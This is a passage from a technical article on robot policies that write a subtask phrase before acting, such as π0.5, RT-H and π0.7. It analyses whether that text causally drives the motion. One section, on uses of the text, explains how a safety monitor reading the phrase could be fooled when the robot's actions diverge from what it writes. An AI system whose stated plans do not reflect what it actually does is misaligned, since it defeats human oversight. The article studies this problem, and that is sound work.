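# Robot policies that write a subtask and act on it within one network

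## Why a robot would write down its next step before moving

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Many VLAs compute these commands directly. Others first write a short phrase, such as "pick up the plate", and then compute a motion with that phrase as one of the inputs. The best known of these is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2025. It is unclear how reliably the phrase predicts what the robot will do, because the part of the network that computes the motion also receives the camera images and could often produce a sensible movement from those alone.

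To build such a policy, engineers usually take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term vision-language-action model (VLA) to Google DeepMind's RT-2, which wrote robot actions in the same kind of symbols that a language model uses for text. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a VLA more narrowly as a model that generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

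Take a robot in a kitchen it has never seen, with the instruction "put the dishes in the sink". That overall instruction is the task prompt. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested their model on this task, among others, in homes absent from its training data. Their robots have two arms with grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. Besides the images, the network receives the robot's proprioceptive state, meaning readings of its own body: joint angles, gripper positions, the height of the torso, the speed of the base. What comes out is an action chunk, a short run of future motor commands that the network computes in one go. The company's plain-language account, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives the size of a chunk as 50 steps, or one second of movement. Each step sets 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot. In symbols, a VLA without any written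 subtask learns

P(action chunk | images, robot state, task prompt),

that is, how probable each possible movement is given those three inputs.

Many of the household tasks in these trials took two to five minutes, so the network has to produce well over a hundred one-second chunks under the same prompt. "Put the dishes in the sink" applies equally when the gripper is closing on a plate and when it is releasing a cup over the basin, so it does little to distinguish those moments. A subtask such as "pick up the plate" distinguishes them better. Splitting the task also widens the range of useful training data. Black and colleagues point out that the network can learn the motion partly from other robots, including simpler arms bolted to a table, while the choice of the next step can draw on web data and on people who talked a robot through a chore one command at a time.

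The planner chooses the next subtask and writes it as a short phrase, called the subtask text. The controller receives this text and produces the motion for the subtask. One network may do both jobs.

### From a menu of skills to a single network

The planner and controller were originally separate models. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which combined a large language model with a set of robot skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, the language model estimated the probability that the label was a sensible next step for the user's instruction. A second model, trained by trial and error in simulation, estimated the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, and added its label to the plan.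 It repeated this process until the highest-scoring label was "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful; in a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. So the robot could have the right plan in words and still fail to carry it out. When the team removed the planner and gave each full instruction directly to the controller, it succeeded on none of the 101. Unfamiliar wording explains a good part of that failure, so the result is weaker evidence for splitting tasks up than it first appears. The controller failed even on requests that needed only one skill, such as "Let go of the coke can", but it succeeded on 60% of these when the team replaced each request with the nearest command the controller had been trained on.

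Ahn and colleagues described SayCan's output as an interpretable plan, and in one respect the description was justified. The controller received a skill's label and a view of the scene but not the user's instruction, so the instruction could affect the robot's movements only through the label. However, SayCan could not carry out a request that no combination of its existing skills could satisfy. Adding to those skills required a working new skill, an estimate of its chance of success and a new example for the language model.

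*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) dropped both the menu and the second model, using one vision-language model to answer two queries in turn. The model first uses the image and the task to predict a "language motion", a phrase like "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". It then uses the image, the task and that phrase to predict the action. The extra step was meant to exploit movements that different tasks share. Picking up a can and pouring a cup sound unrelated, but the arm does much the same thing in both until it has hold of the object. On eight difficult tasks with ten trials each, RT-H outperformed RT-2 by 15% on average. A variant that replaced the phrases with numbered clusters of similar actions did only slightly worse, so the benefit may not come entirely from words.

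In RT-H, software generated more than 2,500 different phrases from the arm's recorded movements, so each phrase nearly summarizes the action it goes with. Still, the same phrase can produce different motions. In one scene, "move arm forward" moved the arm towards a napkin dispenser with a slight tilt for the grasp. In another, it moved the arm at a downward angle and turned the gripper to keep it clear of a cereal dispenser. Belkhale and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength, since the phrase gives neither a speed nor an exact direction and the network has to get those from other information.

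RT-H also let a person see the predicted phrase and type a different one. With these corrections, the success rate was nearly perfect. Because the person was watching the scene and choosing helpful phrases, this shows that good phrases can steer the arm, but not that the arm will follow any phrase. Belkhale and colleagues do illustrate a few cases in which the arm followed phrases that did not suit the task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close.

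In π0.5, the phrase describes a step of a chore instead of a movement of the arm, and people instead of software wrote the training labels. One network again both writes the phrase and produces the action, where many earlier systems had used two networks; Kadam and Parsa call this arrangement an internal hierarchy. Belkhale and colleagues had already noted that a finer phrase is harder to predict but gives the action more guidance. "Pick up the plate" is a coarse phrase. It doesn't specify which hand, which edge of the plate, what path or what speed to use, so the network has to work these out from its other inputs.

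### Three claims about the same phrase

In a text bottleneck, a given kind of information can reach the actions only through the subtask text. A direct path lets the images, the robot's state or the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) influence the motion without passing through that text. A design can close one direct path and leave others open, so a description of a text bottleneck should specify which information it restricts. For example, suppose a robot at the counter is given the prompt "put the dishes in the sink" and writes the subtask "pick up the plate". The text could be a bottleneck for the prompt while the images still influence the motion directly.

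The text might be the only route for the task prompt. The controller then has the images and the state of its own arms, but the sentence about dishes and a sink never gets to it:

P(action chunk | images, robot state, subtask text).

Black and colleagues describe π0.5 with this formula and state that the actions do not depend on the task prompt. *τ0-VLA* (2026), a more recent hierarchy, also gives its controller the generated subtask as the language command. To test the claim, one can check the controller's inputs, then change the prompt, say to "clear the table", while keeping the images, the robot's state and the subtask "pick up the plate" the same. The motion should not change. But a model could pass this test and still ignore the subtask. If there is a single plate on the counter, the model could infer the same movement from the image alone.

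A far stronger claim would make the text the only route for everything, so that the actions depend on the phrase alone. Slide the plate a hand's breadth to the left and the motion would not change; the gripper would close on air. A robot that has to grasp things in a new kitchen cannot work like this. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the successor line to π0.5, make the same point about "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. One case of identical words and different motions is enough to refute the claim for a given model, and RT-H's two ways of moving the arm forward are such a case. (The task differed as well as the scene, but either way something other than the phrase shaped the motion.)

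In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study of driving, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define the strictest form of faithful reasoning as a chain in which each written step depends only on the one before and the action depends only on the last step. Taken literally, this would mean computing the steering from the last written step alone, with no direct input from the view of the road. They acknowledge that this ideal rests on a strong assumption, and for training they use a looser check on whether observation, text and action are consistent.

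The third possibility is that the text is one input among several:

P(action chunk | images, robot state, task prompt, subtask text).

RT-H is built this way apart from the robot state. So is the system in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), whose controller receives both the overall instruction and the subtask. In π0.7 the prompt can hold both, and the model can also run without the subtask. The network diagrams of these systems don't show how much the subtask affects the actions. The effect could be large in one scene and close to zero in the next. Measuring it takes an intervention, a test that changes one input and holds the others fixed. For example, a tester can replace "pick up the plate" with "pick up the cup", keep the same images, state and prompt, and see whether the arm goes somewhere else. π0.5 needs this test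 just as much, because its images can affect the actions directly even if its task prompt can affect them only through the subtask.

### What people want to use the text for

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, made an early case for agents that write down what they are about to do. If people can read the plan, they can find out why things go wrong, correct the plan, or halt the agent before it does something unsafe. Hu and Clune tested halting in BabyAI, a simulated grid world of rooms, keys and coloured balls. They prohibited certain acts, such as touching anything red or picking up any ball, and stopped the agent whenever it wrote that it was about to do one. This prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour.

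The BabyAI result is good, but the setting favours it. The training text was translated from the internal state of the program that generated the training actions, so words and actions matched from the start, apart from some noise added on purpose. BabyAI also has only a handful of discrete actions, like "pickup", which a short sentence can state completely, whereas it can't fully describe a second of movement in two robot arms. The module that chose the actions also received the mission and the agent's view of the grid, so it didn't have to rely on the text alone. The experiment shows that the text was a reliable guide to the agent's actions in that world, but not that it determined them.

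Whether the distinction matters depends on how the text is used. If a person reads "pick up the plate" and moves aside, the text and the motion need to agree, but it doesn't matter why, as long as they keep agreeing. Someone who overwrites the phrase with "pick up the cup" needs the new text to change what the arm does. The most demanding use is a safety monitor that stops the robot when the text mentions a knife. The monitor fails if the robot reaches for the knife while the text still reads "pick up the plate", which a direct path could allow.

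Watching a robot on ordinary days will not show whether the subtask it writes guides its motion. Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at its action. They show formally that consistency checks cannot establish the second, because a model can write text that matches its behaviour at every step while computing that behaviour without using the text. In the kitchen, the phrase and the motion might agree simply because both respond to the same picture of a plate. That agreement could hold for months and then fail in a cluttered or unfamiliar scene, where the person reading the text needs it most.

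## How π0.5 and similar models produce a subtask and an action

π0.5 divides the choice of a movement into two predictions. Black and colleagues write the division as

P(subtask, action chunk | observation, task prompt) = P(subtask | observation, task prompt) × P(action chunk | observation, subtask),

where the observation is the images plus the robot's state. The first factor on the right is the planner's prediction and the second is the controller's.

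Black and colleagues leave the task prompt out of the controller's term in the equation. The rules of probability alone would keep it, giving P(action chunk | observation, task prompt, subtask). In effect, they assume that a controller with a view of the counter and the subtask "pick up the plate" doesn't also need the longer instruction "put the dishes in the sink".

### One cycle, from camera images to motor commands

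The network has two parts, a backbone and an action expert. The backbone is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Black and colleagues built it from PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model. The action expert is a second transformer, with 300 million parameters, that produces only movements. Both have 18 layers, but the action expert's layers are half as wide.

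Suppose the robot stands at the counter with the prompt "put the dishes in the sink". The planner step uses all four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. An image encoder turns small patches of each picture into vectors. The prompt enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software rounds each reading of the robot's state to one of a fixed set of values and places the result among the words, so the subtask is not the only text that can affect the arms. The backbone then writes the subtask one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one and adds it to the sequence. This repeats until the phrase "pick up the plate" is complete.

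For the controller step, the software drops the backward camera's image and gives the backbone the three images from the forward and wrist cameras, along with the state and the subtask. The action expert uses the backbone's activations to compute the action chunk, which has 900 numbers on a robot that uses 18 per step. The robot's motors track these targets 50 times a second under simple feedback control. Black and colleagues put no path planner or collision check between the network and the motors, so anything that influences the action chunk also influences what the robot physically does.

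The planner runs less often than the controller, so one subtask phrase usually covers several action chunks. Black and colleagues don't give the interval between updates. Until the next update, the phrase can be out of date. For example, the gripper may already hold the plate while the text still reads "pick up the plate".

The two steps share the backbone, which holds nearly 90% of the parameters. The action expert is used only in the controller step. The motion is connected to the phrase because the phrase becomes part of the controller's input. Sharing a backbone would not be enough to connect them, since the same parameters can compute a phrase from one input and a movement from another.

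### How the action expert turns noise into a movement

Writing a phrase means choosing from a list of tokens, but 900 numbers that have to form one smooth movement call for something else. π0.5 uses flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into a realistic example in small steps. During training, software takes a recorded action chunk *a* and an equally large set of random numbers *ω* and mixes them:

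mixture = τ × *a* + (1 − τ) × *ω*.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert receives the mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's activations, and learns to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted and true differences. Black and colleagues choose low values of τ more often than high ones, so the expert trains mostly on mixtures that are largely noise.

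If one of the 900 numbers has a recorded value of 0.6 and its noise is −0.2, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the expert should predict −0.8, the noise minus the recorded value. When the robot is running, there is no recorded movement to mix in, so the expert starts from pure noise. It predicts the difference, and software subtracts a fraction of that prediction from the current value. π0.5 does this ten times per chunk. If the steps are equal and the predictions perfect, each step adds 0.08, and the number goes from −0.2 to 0.6.

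Starting from random noise is useful because there is often more than one good movement. A gripper can approach a plate from the left or the right, and a network that learned the average of the two would steer it down the middle. With flow matching, one random start can lead to the left-hand grasp and another to the right-hand one. This means π0.5 can produce different movements from the same images, state and text. A test of whether changing "plate" to "cup" changes the motion therefore has to use the same noise for both or compare many samples of each.

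### Which parts of the network can read which

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention. At each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with larger weights for those the network computes to be more relevant. A mask sets which tokens each token can attend to. In π0.5, the backbone and the action expert interact only through attention, so the mask determines what information can pass between them.

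The mask also has to handle a second format for movements, which π0.5 uses in training. This format expresses movements as tokens using a code called FAST, which is shorter than the simplest method of giving each number its own token, which takes 900 tokens for one second of movement. As Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, FAST first uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite the path of each joint as a sum of slow and fast waves. It then rounds the strength of each wave, and many of the values become zero because smooth movements consist mostly of slow waves. Finally, byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences into single tokens.

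In an appendix, Black and colleagues set out the mask as follows:

| Tokens | What they can attend to |
|---|---|
| The prefix: images, prompt text and robot state | Everything else in the prefix |
| FAST action tokens (training only) | The prefix and earlier FAST tokens |
| Action expert's tokens | The prefix and one another |

The action expert has no access to the FAST tokens because they encode the movement it is supposed to predict. With access, it could learn to copy the movement from the tokens during training, and would then fail on a real robot, where those tokens aren't available.

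Information also flows only from the backbone to the expert. Backbone tokens cannot attend to the expert's tokens, so the movement being generated cannot affect the current subtask. The model predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" before the expert computes the movement. Once the arms have moved, the result can affect later subtasks only through new images and joint readings.

### What the network learns from

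Black and colleagues trained π0.5 in two stages. The first lasted 280,000 steps and involved no action expert at all. The backbone learned to predict the next token, whether this belonged to an answer about a photograph, a subtask or a movement in FAST code. For the second stage, of 80,000 steps, they added the action expert with random starting values and trained on a combined loss:

total loss = token loss + α × flow-matching loss,

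with α set to 10. (The first stage amounts to α = 0.)

The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from other sources, including arms fixed to a table, robots in laboratories and images from the web. The second stage dropped the laboratory recordings and kept only successful episodes below a certain length.

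When a recorded robot task had several parts, annotators labelled each part by hand with a subtask. In Physical Intelligence's example, an image of an unmade bed is labelled "pick up the pillow". The network learned to predict the label from the observation and the overall command, and to predict the movement given the label. Annotators also drew boxes around relevant objects, and the network learned to predict these boxes before the subtask.

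Annotators described movements that operators had already made, so the labels should match the movements, apart from mistakes. But the label helps the network little in recordings where the image alone is enough to determine the movement.

Another set of examples came from what Black and colleagues call verbal instruction. Expert users directed a robot in real time by choosing one subtask command after another, and an already trained controller carried them out. These sessions make up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots. They were meant to improve the planner by giving it examples of commands that work well with this type of controller. A good subtask in this sense leads the controller to succeed, which is slightly different from accurately describing the next step.

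### One pass or two, and whether the controller gets the prompt

Black and colleagues don't say whether the subtask and the movement come from one pass through the backbone or two. In a single pass, the network could conceivably write the subtask at the end of its input, and the action expert could then attend to everything before it, including the activations for the task prompt.

Several details of π0.5 suggest that it uses two passes instead. The planner uses four cameras and the controller three. Every token in the prefix can attend to every other, so by the end of the planner's pass the activations for the forward image already contain information from the backward camera. Deleting the backward camera's tokens would not remove that information. The controller also runs more often than the planner, and each new set of images needs its own pass. Finally, the mask lets the action expert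 attend only to the prefix and its own tokens, so the subtask can affect the movement only if it is in the prefix. This means that the software enters the subtask as input text after the planner has written it.

This is a fairly safe inference from the design. It also fits an experiment in which Black and colleagues replaced the planner with GPT-4 or a person and left the controller's procedure unchanged. Neither replacement can supply the backbone's activations, so words must be enough to run the controller.

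It is harder to establish whether the action expert ever receives the task prompt. According to the factorisation at the start, it does not. But in the training loss that Black and colleagues give, the expert's prediction depends on the noisy action chunk, the observation and ℓ, their symbol for the task prompt, and not on the subtask. They also write that the network learns subtasks and actions "based on the current observation and high-level command", which again includes the prompt as an input.

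There are two plausible explanations. The symbol ℓ may stand for whatever instruction comes with a training example, which for controller examples could be the subtask. Black and colleagues use ℓ in this general way when they introduce VLAs. Alternatively, the expert may have had the full prompt during some or all of its training. In one comparison, Black and colleagues skipped the planner and gave the task prompt straight to the controller, and the robot still performed well, which suggests that the expert had at least some practice with such prompts.

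Black and colleagues describe π0.5 as replacing the task prompt with the subtask in the controller's input at run time. Their equations and prose leave it unclear whether the same replacement happens during training. This matters for anyone who wants to treat the subtask as the only route by which the prompt affects the action, because a controller trained on both texts could use either one if it were available.

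### Protecting the backbone from the action expert

Adding an untrained action expert to a trained backbone can degrade what the backbone learned from the web. When a network makes an error in training, an algorithm works backwards through the network and computes a correction, called a gradient, for each part that contributed to the output. At first the expert's output is close to random, so the corrections it sends into the backbone are poor. Driess and colleagues illustrate the problem with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

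Their remedy is knowledge insulation. It leaves the expert's access to the backbone as it was and blocks the corrections on the way back. In an attention layer, the expert's tokens compute

P_ab × sg(V_b) + P_aa × V_a.

V_b and V_a are the attention values of the backbone's tokens and the expert's own tokens. P_ab and P_aa are the attention weights that the expert's tokens apply to those values. The function sg, for "stop-gradient", leaves the numbers unchanged when the network runs, but in training it blocks gradients from passing back through that point. Driess and colleagues also apply it to the backbone's keys when computing P_ab.

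With these corrections blocked, the backbone learns to represent information useful for movement by predicting FAST tokens throughout training. When Driess and colleagues instead froze the backbone and trained only the new parts, the robot scored 0%, because a model trained on web images does not represent a scene in the way a controller needs.

The method also made training faster. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. Each step of the method takes about 20% more computation, since the network learns two versions of every movement, but the reduction in steps far outweighs this. Using FAST tokens while the robot is running would be a poor alternative because it is slow. An earlier model, π0-FAST, did this and took about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to compute one second of movement.

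The results on following instructions are more mixed. In a task where the robot had to put a named item in a drawer, blocking the corrections clearly made it follow the instruction more often. In the table-clearing task, a version that didn't block them also did well, as long as its training included web data. Protecting the backbone thus seems to help, whether by blocking the corrections or by training on web data. Driess and colleagues concede that their robots still sometimes ignore instructions. They suspect that correlations in the training data let a model predict the right movement from the images alone.

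The April 2025 version of π0.5 did not yet use the complete method. Driess and colleagues describe its second stage as joint training, their term for training both parts together without the block. Their own version adds the block and merges the two stages into one.

### How π∗0.6 and π0.7 changed the design

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a later model to improve through practice at tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes. The model has a 4-billion-parameter backbone, based on Google's Gemma 3, and an 860-million-parameter action expert. It uses knowledge insulation and, like π0.5, updates the subtask less often than the action.

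The main difference for present purposes is in the equation. Amin and colleagues train the model on the sum

log P(subtask | observation, prompt) + log P(FAST tokens | observation, prompt, subtask) + log P(action chunk | observation, prompt, subtask).

Here the controller's term still includes the prompt, so the action expert has access to both the instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and the subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", when it computes the movement. Amin and colleagues write that the action is "effectively conditioned" on the subtask because the action comes later in the sequence. This order makes the subtask available to the expert but doesn't guarantee that the expert uses it.

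π∗0.6 has a further text input that bypasses the subtask. A separate network estimates whether each recorded action made success more likely than expected, and software adds a line to the input that labels the action as positive or negative. On the robot, the line always reads positive, which asks for the better kind of movement. Amin and colleagues place it after the subtask and before the actions so that it affects only the actions. Two runs with the same subtask could therefore move differently because of other words in the input.

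π0.7 takes this much further. Ai and colleagues give an example of its input in which the task is "peel vegetables" and the subtask is "pick up the peeler". The same input specifies a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot is making a mistake, and whether to command joints or the position of the gripper. It can also contain subgoal images, which are pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model with 14 billion parameters draws these from the current camera view and the subtask. The phrase "pick up the peeler" can thus reach the controller twice, as words and as a picture of a gripper holding a peeler.

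During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of this input so that the model could work without them. They included subgoal images in only 25% of examples, and removed the subtask text from 30% of those because the image often contains the same information in more detail. The π0.7 controller was therefore regularly trained to produce actions without a written subtask.

In at least some experiments, π0.7 gets its subtasks from a separate model. Ai and colleagues write that π0.7 combines memory, hierarchy and goal images "in a single model", but in the running system they describe, a high-level policy "based on the same architecture" supplies the subtasks. Their notes on hardware list this policy alongside π0.7 as another model. In experiments where a person first coached the robot through a new task, they made the planner by training a copy of π0.7 further on the coach's instructions,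 so the planner and the controller have different parameters. A person can also take over the planner's role entirely.

The parts of π0.7 also run at different speeds. The controller takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk, while generating a set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds. The controller uses the latest subtask and images it has, without waiting for new ones. When the subtask changes from "open the air fryer" to "pick up the sweet potato", the controller may briefly use the new subtask with images of the old goal.

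| | π0.5 | π∗0.6 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Action expert | 300 million parameters | 860 million | 860 million |
| Source of the subtask | The same network | The same network | A second model or a person |
| Task prompt in the controller's input | No, according to the factorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections from expert to backbone | Allowed in the 2025 paper | Blocked | Blocked |

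Only π0.5 is described as letting the task prompt influence the action solely through the subtask. The newer models drop that restriction to give the controller more information.

### What the public version of π0.5 runs

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in September 2025 through openpi, its public collection of code and trained models, but the release lacks parts of the system described in the paper. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the documentation for a version of the model in the LeRobot software library, the original release did not include subtask prediction or action tokenization, and only the flow-matching part is supported for training and running the model. The LeRobot team is working on adding the rest.

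In a proposed change to openpi, a programmer with the username taivu1998 describes the same gap. The existing code runs the public π0.5 as a VLA that predicts actions directly from the prompt, without writing a subtask. The change would add an option, off by default, for the model to write a subtask and then act on it.

Suppose a research group downloads π0.5, changes the instruction from "pick up the plate" to "pick up the cup", and finds that the arm still goes to the plate. This result is evidence of how well the controller follows its language input, but it doesn't test whether π0.5 acts on subtasks it wrote itself, because it wrote none in this setup. The model's training may also differ from what the paper describes. *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)*, a modified copy of the repository, describes its π0.5 as trained with knowledge insulation.

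Even a version that writes subtasks may not have learned to plan. *pi05 subtask*, a model that outside developers published on Hugging Face, adds the missing subtask output and trains it for 100 steps on 30 recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. These recordings had no public subtask labels, so the developers used the task prompt as the label, which could only teach the model to repeat its instruction. Before citing a test of "π0.5" as evidence about written subtasks, it is therefore worth checking that the model wrote a subtask during the test and was trained on real subtask labels.

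## What the subtask text can and cannot constrain

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. If the subtask text were the only guide to the robot's movement, the graph would be a simple chain:

images and robot state → subtask text → movement.

π0.5 has a further arrow that runs from the images and state straight to the movement.

An arrow shows only that an influence is possible. Its strength depends on training and can be close to zero, so a network with all the arrows may behave as if it had only some of them. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested which arrows have a real effect in language models that write out their reasoning before an answer. They distinguish four structures. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the reasoning and only the reasoning affects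 the answer. In a common cause, the instruction affects both, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. A full connection has every arrow, and an isolated answer is affected by neither the instruction nor the reasoning.

Bao and colleagues tested which graph applied by changing one part of the input and holding the others fixed. When they put errors into GPT-3.5's reasoning on mathematical word problems, its accuracy fell from 74% to 2%. Rewording the instruction made no difference, so this looked like a chain. On long additions, errors in the reasoning hardly mattered (78% against 76%), but a misleading hint in the instruction cut accuracy to 23%, so there the reasoning and the answer had a common cause. *Correlation or Causation*, a 2025 paper that uses the same four graphs, says that the text in a common-cause graph is closer to an explanation of the model's hidden belief than to reasoning.

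GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a test that finds no significant effect doesn't prove there is none. Still, the same network fit different causal graphs on different tasks, which no one could have learned from a diagram of its architecture. For the robot in the kitchen, the common cause would be the picture of the plate. Even the chain result is weaker than it sounds, because Bao and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction but always left the question in the input. A robot's images are more like the question than like the instruction.

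### Two meanings of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two senses in which written reasoning can be faithful. It is mechanistically faithful if overwriting the text would change the movement to whatever the new text leads to, and the observation can affect the movement only through the text. It is behaviourally faithful if the observation, text and movement fit together in recordings of the model's ordinary behaviour.

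Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as "turn right", before it outputs a path for the car. They assess behavioural faithfulness by checking five pairs for consistency: the scene with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the path with the decision, and the path with the justification. A recording passes only if every pair is consistent. For π0.5, the natural pairs to check would be the images with the subtask and the subtask with the movement.

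A policy can pass these checks without being mechanistically faithful. Suppose two robots have planners that always name the object nearest the gripper. The first robot's controller moves to the named object, while the second's ignores the phrase and moves to the nearest object. If a plate is in front of a cup, both robots write "pick up the plate" and pick it up. Their recordings would match no matter how long they ran. But if a tester replaces the phrase with "pick up the cup", the first robot reaches past the plate for the cup, while the second still picks up the plate.

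Foutter and colleagues also argue the reverse, that a mechanistically faithful model will always pass the consistency checks. This claim is less secure because their definition covers only the route by which information reaches the movement, not what the words mean. A controller that always moved to the cup when it received the word "plate" would depend entirely on the text, yet its movements would never match it. Foutter and colleagues exclude such cases in their proof sketch by assuming that each step also follows from the previous one in meaning.

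Foutter and colleagues' example is more permissive than their strict chain. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the view of the road must not return it to its original course. The camera images could still affect how sharply it turns. A reasonable standard for π0.5 would be similar. If someone changes the subtask to "pick up the cup", the gripper has to go to the cup, but the policy can use the images to locate it.

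### What the controller learns about the prompt

Information theory gives a way to state which information the text restricts. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y adds about X, on average, for someone who already knows Z. If π0.5's controller never receives the task prompt, as the factorisation by Black and colleagues implies, then

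I(movement; prompt | observation, subtask) = 0.

The prompt doesn't help predict the movement once the controller's images, the robot's state and the subtask are known. In this sense, the subtask text is a bottleneck for the prompt.

The prompt can still make a large difference, but only by changing the phrase. Suppose it is "put the dishes in the sink and be gentle with the blue plate", and the planner writes "pick up the plate". The request to be gentle never reaches the controller. The phrase also limits how much the prompt can affect any one movement:

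I(movement; prompt | observation) ≤ H(subtask | observation).

H is the entropy, here the average number of bits needed to identify the subtask once the observation is known. If four subtasks are equally likely given what the cameras show, the prompt can contribute at most 2 bits to the next movement.

Over several minutes, though, the robot's actions change the room in ways that reflect the prompt. After the robot has put two cups in the sink, the images show them there, and perhaps a third on the counter. A controller could continue the chore from this view even if the current subtask text were wrong. The equation above still holds at each step because the observation includes these changes.

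In π0.5, only the planner receives the backward camera's image, so that image can affect the robot's movement only through the subtask text. This assumes that the planner and controller run as separate passes, which the design suggests. If a person walks up behind the robot and no other camera shows them, their presence can change the movement only if it changes the subtask. The controller receives the joint readings and the images from the other three cameras directly, so these can affect movement without changing the subtask.

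### Two bits from the phrase and eighteen from the image

Suppose a plate, a cup, a bowl and a fork are somewhere in a cube 64 cm on each side, and each is equally likely to be the next thing the robot should pick up. Naming one of the four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Locating it to the nearest centimetre means choosing one of 64 × 64 × 64 = 2¹⁸ cells, which takes 18 bits.

The phrase "pick up the plate" contains none of those 18 bits, so the controller has to get them from the images. With the images alone, the controller can narrow the 262,144 cells down to four, one for each object. The phrase then reduces the four to one. Without the images, the phrase wouldn't rule out any cells. How much the text contributes to the movement therefore depends on what other information the controller has.

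A planner could write down some of this geometry. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 so that the backbone plans with a series of waypoints instead of a phrase. In their simulated tasks, each waypoint specifies the arm's target configuration with six numbers, each with 300 possible values. That allows up to about 49 bits per waypoint, not counting the gripper command and the duration, compared with 2 bits for choosing among four objects.

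Even so, Xie and colleagues kept the images in the controller's input. A waypoint covers up to 1.6 seconds in simulation, and moving in a line between waypoints would not correct for the plate slipping or the arm drifting in that time. NoTVLA, one of the systems they compare with their own, has no learned controller and instead fits a smooth curve through the planned positions, so it can't correct its movement until the next plan arrives.

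This is the main argument for a direct path from the images to the movement. An engineer who removed that path to make the text constrain the movement more would have to put the geometry into the text and update the text about as fast as the scene changes.

### Why training may leave the text unused

A controller that receives a subtask phrase may not learn to use it. Suppose every training scene has only one sensible subtask, such as picking up a plate when nothing else is on the counter. The images then determine the phrase, so the text adds no information, and a controller that ignores it can reach the same training loss as one that uses it.

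Suppose that 10% of the scenes have four equally likely subtasks and the rest have only one. The text provides 2 bits of information in the ambiguous scenes and none in the others, or 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 bits on average. A controller that ignored the text and guessed would still choose the right object in all of the unambiguous scenes and a quarter of the ambiguous ones, or 92.5% of scenes overall.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, prove the general version for instructions that a user gives to a robot:

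0 ≤ H(action | images) − H(action | images, text) ≤ H(text | images).

The middle expression is the extra loss of the best possible controller that ignores the text. It can't exceed the entropy of the text given the images, which is low when the scene makes the instruction obvious. Xu and colleagues assume this entropy is low in most robot datasets, because each recording has many different images but only one instruction.

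Subtask labels change several times during a recording, but the scene usually changes with them. The ambiguity also tends to disappear as the movement proceeds. Once the gripper is just above the plate, the images show fairly clearly what it is about to pick up. If picking up an object takes ten action chunks and only the first is ambiguous, the average value of the text in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.02 bits per chunk.

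Xu and colleagues conclude that training produces a policy that ignores language, which goes further than their inequality. A gain of 0.2 bits is small, but training can still find it. When the gain is exactly zero, the inequality doesn't favour either solution. Xu and colleagues add that a policy based on images alone is simpler, which is plausible but not part of the proof. There is also a reason for a real network to use text that adds no information. The inequality compares ideal predictors, and for an actual controller, using the word "plate" may be much easier than working out the next step from the pixels. (The action expert's squared-error loss isn't measured in bits either, so the figures are only a guide to what it rewards.)

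Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how far a robot model can get without language by training one on images alone. LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks mentioned earlier, has four parts, and in three of them each scene has only one task:

| Part of LIBERO | Success without language | Success with language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
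| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

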